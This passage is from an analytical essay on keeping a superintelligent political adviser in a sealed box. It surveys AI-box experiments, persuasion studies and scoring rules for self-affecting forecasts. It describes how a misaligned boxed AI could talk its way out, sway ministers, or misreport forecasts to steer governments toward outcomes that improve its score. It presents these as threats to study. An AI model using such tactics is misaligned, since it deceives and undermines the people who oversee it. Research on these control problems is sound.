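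The halting problem isn't an obstacle here, because nobody has to predict the answer. The operators can let the machine run, wait for a page and read it before passing it on. If no page has appeared by midnight, the timer cuts the power. Pérez-Acle shows that, in the worst case, no perfectly reliable prediction would be much faster than running the program.

A proof about the room still depends on how the room is described. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety guarantee into three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. If the model leaves out the electrical noise from the power cable, the proof doesn't cover signals the system sends through that noise. Inspectors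 can at least measure the noise and add it to the model.

Nobody can give a similar proof about the people who read the screen. Suppose the machine might give one of two answers to the question about value-added tax. One recommends a smaller rise with a rebate, and the other recommends the full rise, with an argument chosen to split the coalition. Both are plain text that fits on the page, so the proof about the screen covers both.

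Excluding the harmful answer requires a definition of harm. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues avoids this problem by treating harm as a single explicit command, and Pérez-Acle acknowledges that his forbidden act is "a specified event, not a model of harm". The adviser has no such command because it can only display text, and the same text may be harmless if an economist reads it but disastrous if a frightened minister does. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. In politics, people also disagree about what counts as harm. A tax rise that pays for other people's pensions makes some households poorer, and parties fight elections over whether that is a harm.

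The guarantee would also need a model of how ministers, parties and voters respond to advice. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious, describing world models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct" even when they draw on the laws of physics. Nobody has a comparable set of laws for how cabinets behave. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with such a proof, somebody must still show that the model matches reality.

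Tegmark and Omohundro suggest making the untrusted AI supply a proof with each recommendation. Finding a proof may take a superintelligence, but checking one takes little computation and doesn't require trusting whoever produced it. This would work well if the AI claimed that a set of tax bands added up to a given total. But if it claimed that a rebate would keep the coalition together, the proof would have to start from assumptions about the coalition partner, and these would probably come from the AI too. A checker could confirm every step of the proof without establishing whether the partner would actually stay.

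## Persuading the people who read the screen

No proof covers the people who read the adviser's answers, so the proposal depends on how well they can resist a bad one. According to the third premise, they stay free to ignore the machine. This is true in the sense that text on a screen can't force anybody to do anything, but people who are free to refuse may still agree. A government would want to know how often its ministers would go along with a machine that was steering them.

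### Release and influence

A misaligned adviser could use persuasion to get released, or it could stay in the box and persuade the government to adopt policies that serve its own goals.

A superintelligent tax adviser might have the sole goal of forecasting revenue accurately. To get released, it would have to persuade someone to run a cable into its sealed room, which every operator knows is forbidden. But it could influence policy simply by recommending that the government replace several volatile taxes with a few steady ones and make companies report their sales weekly instead of quarterly. Both measures would make revenue easier to forecast, and both have respectable arguments in their favour. A cabinet could adopt them after an honest debate, which would serve the machine's goal without anyone releasing it.

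Safeguards against escape don't stop the machine from persuading the people who read its advice. A government can require two keys for the room, rotate the operators, and order them never to connect the machine to anything. That order is fairly easy to follow because it forbids one act in all cases. A similar order to reject all of the machine's policy advice would leave a cabinet with no reason to consult it. Ministers have to judge each recommendation on its merits, and much of their evidence comes from the machine.

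### Vinge's locked house

The best-known early argument against confinement comes from *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. Vinge, a science-fiction writer, had little doubt that the captives would find a way out after some years of their own time.

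Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming soon but argued that people could confine such machines, examine what they produced and use it safely. Examining the output works better for a bridge design, which engineers can test on a model, than for political advice, much of which nobody can check in advance.

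Vinge's argument also has a gap, because speed helps only if the prisoner already knows a good deal about the masters or can learn it through the limited connection. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters, five years of the prisoner's time last less than three minutes outside. The masters could speak only about 400 words in that time, so the prisoner would have little new information to think about.

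The AI political adviser is in a better position than Vinge's prisoner because of what it has read, but it still gets feedback on its advice only as fast as the government responds. It could draft a million versions of a memo overnight, but might receive the cabinet's reaction to just one of them each week.

Vinge called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He thought strong superhumanity would differ in kind, since a dog's mind would gain no human insight from running at high speed for a thousand years. The locked-house thought experiment concerns the weak kind, whereas the adviser in this proposal would be the strong kind. The adviser would presumably be more dangerous than the prisoner in the house, but the thought experiment gives little idea of how it would behave.

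### The AI-box games

In 2002, when people said that no words could ever make them let an AI out, Yudkowsky would offer to play the AI in a text chat lasting at least two hours. If the other player, the gatekeeper, kept him in the box, he would pay them a small sum. He played Nathan Russell in March for 10 dollars and David McFadzean in July for 20, and both let him out.

Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules after the second game. The person playing the AI may say anything within the story but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the full two hours but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The gatekeeper decides alone and can't consult friends. Only a deliberate, voluntary release counts as a win for the AI. Neither player may reveal what was said, so that sceptics can't read the transcript and decide that they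 would have held out.

Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he reports that he won the first, lost the other two and then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. In total, he won three of his five games. Another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 games. According to the Alignment Forum, both men won many of their games but not all. Corwin approached his own subjects and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents came to him.

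Other players have since reported results. Tuxedage describes playing one game as the gatekeeper and one as the AI in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Another player reports a loss in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

These games show that someone who has firmly resolved to refuse can still be talked round, but we can't estimate from them how often that would happen. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his five games had been a random sample, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The sample was far from random, since his early opponents were sure they could not lose and the later ones were mostly curious. Players also choose whether to write up a game, and a surprising defeat makes a better story than two hours of refusals. Without transcripts,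 outsiders can't tell whether the winning arguments would work on a trained operator.

The stakes were also artificial. A gatekeeper lost only 10 dollars by giving in, whereas a real operator might cause a disaster. Yudkowsky's two losses came in the games with the largest stakes, which fits the idea that people resist harder when more depends on it, though three games are too few to show this. However, the AI in every game was played by a human who had only a couple of hours, so the human players' losses are weak evidence of how a superintelligence would do.

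The rules of the AI-box experiment also don't count influence over the gatekeeper as a win for the AI. If the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape, the AI still hasn't won. A gatekeeper who adopted every policy the AI proposed but never released it would win. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a judge who decides whether the AI has tricked them into accepting a Trojan horse. These would be closer to the situation of a cabinet taking advice from an isolated AI.

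### Experiments on political persuasion

Influence on political opinions is much easier to measure. The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with one of 19 AI models. They told the model which side to argue on one of 707 issues, and compared the ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

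The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted it by nearly 12. The researchers estimated that combining everything that helped would move people by 15.9 points, and those initially opposed by 26.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the original effect.

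Support for a candidate is harder to change than an opinion on an issue. In a *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages before the 2024 election with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbot shifted support by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the shift remained after a month. David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, told *Scientific American* that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

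The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the chatbots moved opposition voters there by about 10 points. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to the journal's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025). So a machine can persuade people who know it has an agenda.

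A third study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had 900 participants debate a topic such as school uniforms for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and party. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a person without it. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 percent of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

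The original paper concluded that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this conclusion in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference was not statistically significant. Other work had already found little benefit from tailoring. In the *Science* study, tailoring added less than half a point, and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

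That is mildly reassuring about an adviser that knows its ministers well, but the experiments gave the models only a few demographic facts and a sentence or two of opinion. The adviser would have a record, possibly covering several years, of which arguments each minister had accepted or rejected.

### Facts, true and false

The number of factual claims the AI made had the strongest influence on persuasion in these studies. In the *Science* experiments, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, and worked better than any other approach tested. When Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbots from using facts, the chatbots became much less persuasive. Training models specifically to persuade also helped. Size helped less, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points.

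Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Across all the *Science* conversations, fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them were wrong.

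The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Rand suspects that a model pressed for more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. If he is right, a superintelligence with a whole ministry's files would have less need to invent anything, and a fact-checker who relied on errors as a warning sign would find nothing wrong.

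Supplying facts is arguably what an adviser is for. A minister who changes their mind about value-added tax because the machine showed them how much poor households spend on food has learned something and is arguably no less free than before, provided the facts are true and representative. But the machine can also mislead by choosing which true facts to show, since, as Rand points out, accurate claims can mislead by omission. The adviser with the forecasting goal could argue for its weekly sales reports using only true statements about tax evasion and leave out what the reports would cost small shops.

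### Chatbots against human experts

Ministers already face skilled human persuaders, such as lobbyists and their own colleagues. A machine would be a new kind of problem mainly if it were more persuasive than they are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers offered the best human persuaders bonuses of up to £1,000, gave most of them time to prepare, and let the debaters choose the issues.

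| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a non-political chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

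The debaters included four world champions. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of people.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged about 294 words and arrived with almost no delay, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

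The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had lied. A ministry would judge accuracy better because it employs people to check claims, but if an economist needed half an hour per claim, checking the 37 claims from one conversation would take more than two working days.

The volume finding suggests that limiting how much the adviser can write would be an easy precaution. A single page of 3,000 characters holds about 500 words, roughly a quarter of what the unrestricted AI wrote in a typical conversation. This limit would help, but probably not enough. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study, a single 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, about two-thirds as much as a full conversation with the model. A machine that answers once and then loses its memory could still be quite persuasive.

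### From opinions to actions

Persuasion may affect a cabinet's actions and opinions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering their names and email addresses on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, people who had talked to the AI about the petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral.

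The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Focusing on facts was among the best ways to raise support for a petition but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Signing rose mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause, while opinions changed most among those who didn't.

If ministers behave similarly, an adviser could affect policy without changing anybody's mind. Most cabinets contain people who already favour a given measure but haven't pushed for it, perhaps because the party is divided or the timing is bad. The machine would only need to prompt them to act. But signing a petition is a much smaller act than voting to raise taxes, which can end a career, so the effect may not be the same size for ministers.

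### From survey participants to a cabinet

None of these experiments tested ministers or senior officials. Most participants were members of the public paid to take part, and unlike finance ministers, many had presumably never thought hard about the issue they discussed. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, though, the AI still led humans by 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

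Sceptics can also point out that the effects are modest for candidates and fade over time. When the researchers contacted the listeners from the expert study again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants were also paid, and few people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a chatbot. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, endorses the view that these systems are not "superhuman persuaders" in a psychological sense. If the gains from computing power continued at the same rate, a model trained with a thousand times as much would be less than five points more persuasive. There may also be a limit to how far anybody can be persuaded.

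Most of these points are more reassuring about elections than about cabinets. If voters hear an argument in June and vote in November, its effect has time to fade. A cabinet might read the machine's answer on Monday and vote on Tuesday, and the tax law would stay in force after the ministers' enthusiasm faded. Ministers would also pay attention to the answers, because the government built the machine to get them. And because cabinets are small, a few people can change the outcome. If ministers are split eleven to nine, two changed minds reverse the decision.

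The people who read the screen would also consult the machine repeatedly. Quattrociocchi thinks that brief experiments probably understate the effect of continuous exposure, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list repeated conversations as an open question. If a cabinet consulted the machine on fifty decisions a year and its advice tipped one in ten, it would tip twenty decisions over a four-year term. That is a lot of influence for a machine with goals of its own, even if each shift in opinion was modest.

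Unlike the survey participants, ministers can ask civil servants for a rebuttal, take time over a decision, and listen to colleagues who want the opposite. Studies with one persuader and one listener are therefore weak evidence of how well a machine would do against an organised opposition. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short warning helps. The general version warned people that language models can sound confident while being selective or having other motives. A more specific version also told them which side the AI had been instructed to argue. Operators could read the general warning every morning, but nobody could write the specific one for them, because the machine is kept in a sealed room precisely because nobody knows its goals.

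Suspicion of bias also helps protect people from being persuaded. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. A government would probably weaken this protection by presenting its adviser as impartial, since a machine is attractive as an adviser because it has no party or career.

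The experiments can't show how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be, because every model tested fell far short of one. The slow gains from computing power support the sceptic, but the larger gains from persuasion training suggest that progress can come from elsewhere, and a misaligned superintelligence might work out for itself what the researchers had to train into their models. Even without further improvement, a government that installed the machine would be asking its ministers to listen every week to a persuader at least as good as the best human debaters in the 2026 tests.

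## Political forecasts that change what they forecast

An adviser whose only goal was to forecast accurately could change what a country does, even if it never tried to persuade anybody. People would act on its forecasts when they voted, moved bank deposits or made laws, and some of those actions would make the forecasts more accurate.

A self-affecting forecast is one whose publication changes the outcome it describes. It can be self-fulfilling, as when a forecast of petrol shortages causes one by sending drivers to fill their tanks, or self-defeating, as when a warning of heavy traffic keeps drivers off the road. Machine-learning researchers study such forecasts under the name performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to the world and the model's use then changes that world.

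### Scoring a forecaster

Builders who want accurate forecasts often score them by squared error, where a lower score is better. If the oracle gives a coalition a 70 percent chance of surviving the year, the error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the coalition survives and 0.7² = 0.49 if it falls.

Suppose the oracle believes that the chance is q but reports r. Its expected error is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

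The term (r − q)² is the expected error added by misreporting, and it is zero only when the oracle reports what it believes. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting one's true expectation gives the best expected score, so squared error is proper. The remaining term, q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the event is, ranging from zero for a certainty to 0.25 for an even chance.

This argument treats q as fixed. John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that the forecaster cannot influence the event, and most work on scoring rules still relies on this assumption, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). If the forecast can change q, the oracle can also reduce its error by making the outcome more certain.

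### An election forecast

In a hypothetical two-candidate election, one candidate would get 48 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so publishing a forecast f of the candidate's share changes that share to 0.48 + 0.4(f − 0.5). The candidate loses 0.4 of a percentage point for each point the forecast is below 50 percent.

A forecast of 48 percent would be correct if kept private, but if the oracle publishes it, the candidate gets 47.2. Publishing 47.2 instead produces 46.9. A self-consistent forecast, meaning one that comes true when published, must satisfy f = 0.28 + 0.4f, which gives f = 0.28/0.6, or about 46.7 percent. Publishing it also widens the gap between the candidates from 4 points to almost 7.

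Voters can also rally to the underdog. If they did so just as strongly, publishing 48 would produce 48.8, and the self-consistent forecast would be about 48.6. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong either tendency is, so the slope of 0.4 is only an illustration.

An accident in Brazil suggests the effect can be large. In the 2018 presidential election, faulty fingerprint readers kept some polling stations open after the first official results came out. Knowing those results raised support for the front-runner, Jair Bolsonaro, by about 6 points in the first round and 12 in the run-off. Partial counts are stronger evidence than a forecast, but if an oracle had called the last five elections correctly, voters might trust it almost as much. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) treats the size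 of the effect as an open question for prediction markets, where people bet on elections, because donors and journalists respond to polls and debates at the same time as prices.

### When a correct forecast exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them. Two papers answered him in 1954. Herbert Simon's paper was about elections, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, used the market for a commodity as its example.

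The argument is easiest to see with a single vote share. If the oracle forecasts 0 percent, the result can't be lower, and if it forecasts 100 percent, the result can't be higher. If the result changes without sudden jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent, it must equal the forecast at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

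The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. A superintelligence with access to a ministry's files would know more about people's reactions than an economist did in 1954, but it would still have to guess how much the public trusted a new machine.

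When voters' response to a forecast changes suddenly at some threshold, there can be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose a small party needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament. If the oracle forecasts less than 5 percent, some supporters of a larger ally vote for the small party instead, and it gets 6 percent. If the oracle forecasts 5 percent or more, they stay with the ally and the small party gets 4 percent, so no forecast the oracle could publish would come true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies.

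The oracle could still be right on average by choosing its forecast at random. If it picked 4.9 or 5.1 percent with equal probability, its forecasts and the results would both average 5 percent, although each forecast would miss by about a percentage point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always achieve a version of this, however abruptly people react, and can learn to do so efficiently from past reactions.

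Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be nearly useless. In his example, an event's true chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. A random mix of forecasts at and just above 50 percent is right on average, yet its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. If the forecaster announces 0 percent, the chance becomes 1 percent and the error is only 0.01. Announcing 100 percent gives the same error. An oracle that chose forecasts to minimize this error would therefore make the event either almost impossible or almost certain, and its score would not favor either outcome.

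### Inaccurate forecasts that score better

A proper scoring rule can even reward an inaccurate forecast. If the election formula describes the candidate's chance of winning instead of the share of the vote, the self-consistent forecast is still 46.7 percent, with an expected squared error of 0.2489. If the oracle announces 40 percent instead, the real chance falls to 44 percent and the expected squared error falls to 0.2480. The forecast is now four points too low, but it also makes the outcome less uncertain, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

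The gain in this example is tiny, but the pattern is general. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that for smooth scoring rules and a broad class of randomly chosen smooth reactions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a chance of zero. They also prove that for the squared error with two outcomes, the gap between the announced and the real chance is at most the strength of the reaction times the forecast's distance from 50 percent. In the example, this limit is 0.4 times 10 points, or 4 points, which is exactly how much the oracle misreports by.

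The gap can be much wider for a weaker candidate. If the self-consistent chance were one in three, the oracle would score best by announcing that the candidate had no chance. That forecast would be false, but voters' response to it would lower the real chance to 20 percent, which is closer to the forecast.

When there are only two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that make the gap as small as they like. But these rules penalize mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than equal mistakes at others, so the oracle might learn to forecast well in one range and poorly in another. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, and most elections and coalition talks have at least three.

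### The bank run

Suppose a bank is safe as long as its customers stay calm, and everybody believes the government's oracle. If the oracle forecasts a run, depositors queue for their money and the bank fails. If it forecasts no run, they stay at home and the bank survives. Either forecast would come true, so even a perfectly accurate oracle decides whether the bank fails by choosing which forecast to give. A confidence vote can work the same way if backbenchers want to be on the winning side. Armstrong and a colleague thought these were the worst questions to put to an oracle whose answers people can hear. Their paper, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), warns against any question where the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it.

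Oesterheld and colleagues use a less extreme version, in which a published chance p produces a run with probability p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Their formula gives these results:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts are self-consistent. The calm one (10 percent) and the disastrous one (90 percent) have the same expected squared error, so even an oracle limited to self-consistent forecasts would have no reason to prefer the calm one. Without that limit, the oracle would minimize its error by announcing that a run is certain, bringing down a bank that would probably have survived.

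Builders can avoid this incentive by repeatedly fitting the oracle's next forecasts to the outcomes that followed its last ones. The oracle then never compares the futures that different forecasts would cause. In the election example, this produces forecasts of 48, 47.2 and 46.9 percent, eventually settling at 46.7. In the bank example, the forecast settles at 10 percent if it starts below 60 and at 90 percent if it starts above. A starting forecast just above 60 therefore still leads to a run, even though nothing in the training favours one. The method also needs many similar events, and a country holds few general elections.

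A government could keep the forecast secret from depositors, but ministers would still react to it. Suppose the ministers read that a bank run is 90 percent likely and guarantee all deposits, and no run follows. The warning was useful, but its squared error is 0.81. The ministers needed separate forecasts of what would happen with the guarantee and without it.

### Advice as conditional forecasts

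Most policy advice relies on conditional forecasts, which state how likely an outcome is if the government takes a given action. A recommendation in effect compares several of these forecasts. A conditional forecast can remain correct even when it prompts the government to prevent the outcome, because the oracle can say that a bank run is likely without a government guarantee and unlikely with one. However, the government can only check the forecast for the action it takes.

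Suppose ministers must choose between two pension reforms, and the oracle knows that policy A would succeed with probability 0.6 and policy B with probability 0.1. The government always adopts the policy the oracle rates higher and scores the oracle on that policy alone.

| Ratings the oracle gives | Policy adopted | Real chance of success | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.60, B 0.10 | A | 0.6 | 0.24 |
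| A 0.05, B 0.10 | B | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The oracle gets a worse score for honest forecasts, even though they lead to the better policy. If it falsely gives A a 0.05 chance of success, the government adopts B, which fails nine times out of ten, as the oracle predicted. Nobody tries A, so the lie is never tested, and an auditor reviewing the oracle's record would find excellent forecasts.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out this problem in 2010. It also affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. In these markets, traders bet on the effects of each policy, and the organisers cancel all bets on policies that nobody adopts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The last trader knows that the market is far too optimistic about solar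 and about right on wind. An honest trader would lead the company to choose wind and earn nothing, because the wind forecast has no error to correct. By claiming that wind is hopeless, the trader gets the company to invest in solar and earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

The oracle can recommend a bad policy without lying about its effects. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, considers an expert who recommends one action and forecasts its outcome. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. If the expert is scored on the accuracy of the forecast, with higher scores being better, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the bad one. To get the higher score, the expert recommends the bad action and forecasts its result correctly. The tax adviser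 that preferred steady taxes had the same incentive, and it wouldn't need to be persuasive if the cabinet simply followed its ratings.

### Choosing policies by lottery

Chen and colleagues give a remedy that works in theory. The government chooses a policy by lottery, giving each some chance of adoption, and divides the oracle's score by the adopted policy's probability. Suppose the higher-rated pension reform gets a 95 percent chance and the other gets 5 percent. If the lottery picks the unlikely reform, the oracle's error on it is multiplied by twenty.

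The division cancels the effect of the ratings on the lottery, so the oracle's expected total error is its error on A plus its error on B, whichever it rates higher. Honest ratings give 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If the oracle rates A at 0.05, its expected error on A rises to 0.54 and its total to 0.63, so it no longer gains by lying. Chen and colleagues compare the government to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

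A scoring rule can reward honest forecasts for every option, whichever is chosen, only if the choice is partly random. If a policy has no chance of adoption, an oracle that believes it is excellent and one that believes it is terrible will expect the same score for any given answer, so no scoring rule can give both an incentive to be honest.

For the pension reforms, the lottery lowers the chance of success only from 60 to 57.5 percent. The political damage would be much greater, because a minister would have to tell parliament that the government knew which reform was better and adopted the other because of a draw. If one of the options were a war, even a 5 percent chance of choosing it by lottery would be intolerable. A government could cut the chance of adopting the lower-rated option to one in a thousand. But a cabinet that made fifty such decisions a year would then adopt a lower-rated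 option only about once in twenty years, and would have to multiply the forecast error by a thousand each time.

Strictly, the oracle only has to believe that the lottery is real. But if the draw never produced a result that ministers disliked, an oracle with access to the news would soon detect that the lottery was rigged.

Governments can randomise some measures. They could try a job-training scheme in districts chosen by lot and score the oracle on the results, but they can't give half the country a different electoral law. Ministers would also test some of the oracle's low ratings if they sometimes overruled it and adopted measures it had rated low. But they would choose those measures for reasons rather than at random, so nobody would know the probability of adoption by which to divide the score.

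Oesterheld and Conitzer study the case without a lottery, where the government always follows the recommendation. A scoring rule that rewards good recommendations then can't also reward accuracy about anything except how valuable the recommended policy will be. Every such rule amounts to giving or selling the oracle shares in the result. That would suit a company with a share price, but a government would first have to measure success as a number. The oracle would then have a stake in that number rising, whereas the original plan was to reward it only for a correct answer.

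*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes another approach, which is to consult several forecasters and score them against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss. Suppose one oracle rates policy A at 0.05 and a rival honestly rates it at 0.6. A government that goes by the most favourable rating adopts A, and the rival's expected error is 0.30 lower than the first oracle's. Neither can gain by steering the government towards a predictable failure, because an easy forecast is equally easy for both. The method works only if the oracles actually compete, and two copies of the same misaligned model might not.

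Even honest ratings can leave out something important, because somebody has to decide which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) extends joint scoring to this problem, so that the experts help choose the outcomes as well as estimating their probabilities. But the government still takes only one action, so it can't find out whether it missed something important about the actions it didn't take. A cabinet might reject a pension reform after asking about its cost and its effect on the coalition, and never learn that the reform would have kept thousands of older people in work.

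## Why political questions are a hard case for an oracle

Publishing a forecast can affect whether it comes true, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one. Publication can't change whether a theorem is true, so an oracle that answered only mathematical questions would avoid most of the scoring problems that affect political forecasts. This counts against the fourth premise, which treats politics and society as the safe subjects. The danger of a question depends partly on what the machine has to know to answer it and on whether people can check the answer. Political questions are risky on both counts, even though a question about pensions sounds less dangerous than one about viruses or missiles.

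### What the rule restricts

Limiting operators to political and social questions restricts what they may ask, but the machine remains just as capable in other subjects, including dangerous ones. Political questions also have no clear boundary with technical ones. A thorough answer to a government's question about preparing for the next pandemic, for example, would include a good deal of virology.

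The rule still does some good because it stops ministers from ordering inventions that nobody understands. But *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, comes close to the opposite of premise 4. It argues that oracles for narrow technical fields are safer, while political and economic questions demand general ability and detailed knowledge of human behaviour. An oracle would need the same knowledge to manipulate people.

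Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, call the narrow kind a "domain-specific oracle". Their example is a computer algebra system, a program that solves equations and works out integrals. Such a program needs no information about people, but a political adviser does. To forecast that a coalition party will rebel over value-added tax, the adviser has to know what the party's members fear, what they have promised and whom they trust. With that knowledge, it could also work out which argument would calm them and which would split them. Choosing a sentence that gets a desired reaction from a minister mostly requires predicting how the minister will react to it.

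The proposal is supposed to work even if nobody knows what the machine wants, so it can't rely on the machine being like a good diplomat who knows a great deal about human weakness but doesn't want to manipulate people. Restricting an oracle to a narrow subject doesn't guarantee safety either. Sarma and Hay warn that flaws in a mathematical oracle could become dangerous if it were part of a larger system, which might exploit those flaws to give answers that are hard to verify.

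### Leaving the knowledge out

Builders might try to train the adviser without the knowledge it would need to manipulate people. The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to let anybody download the model. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot cut this material from both the training text and the practice exercises, while trying to preserve general programming skill.

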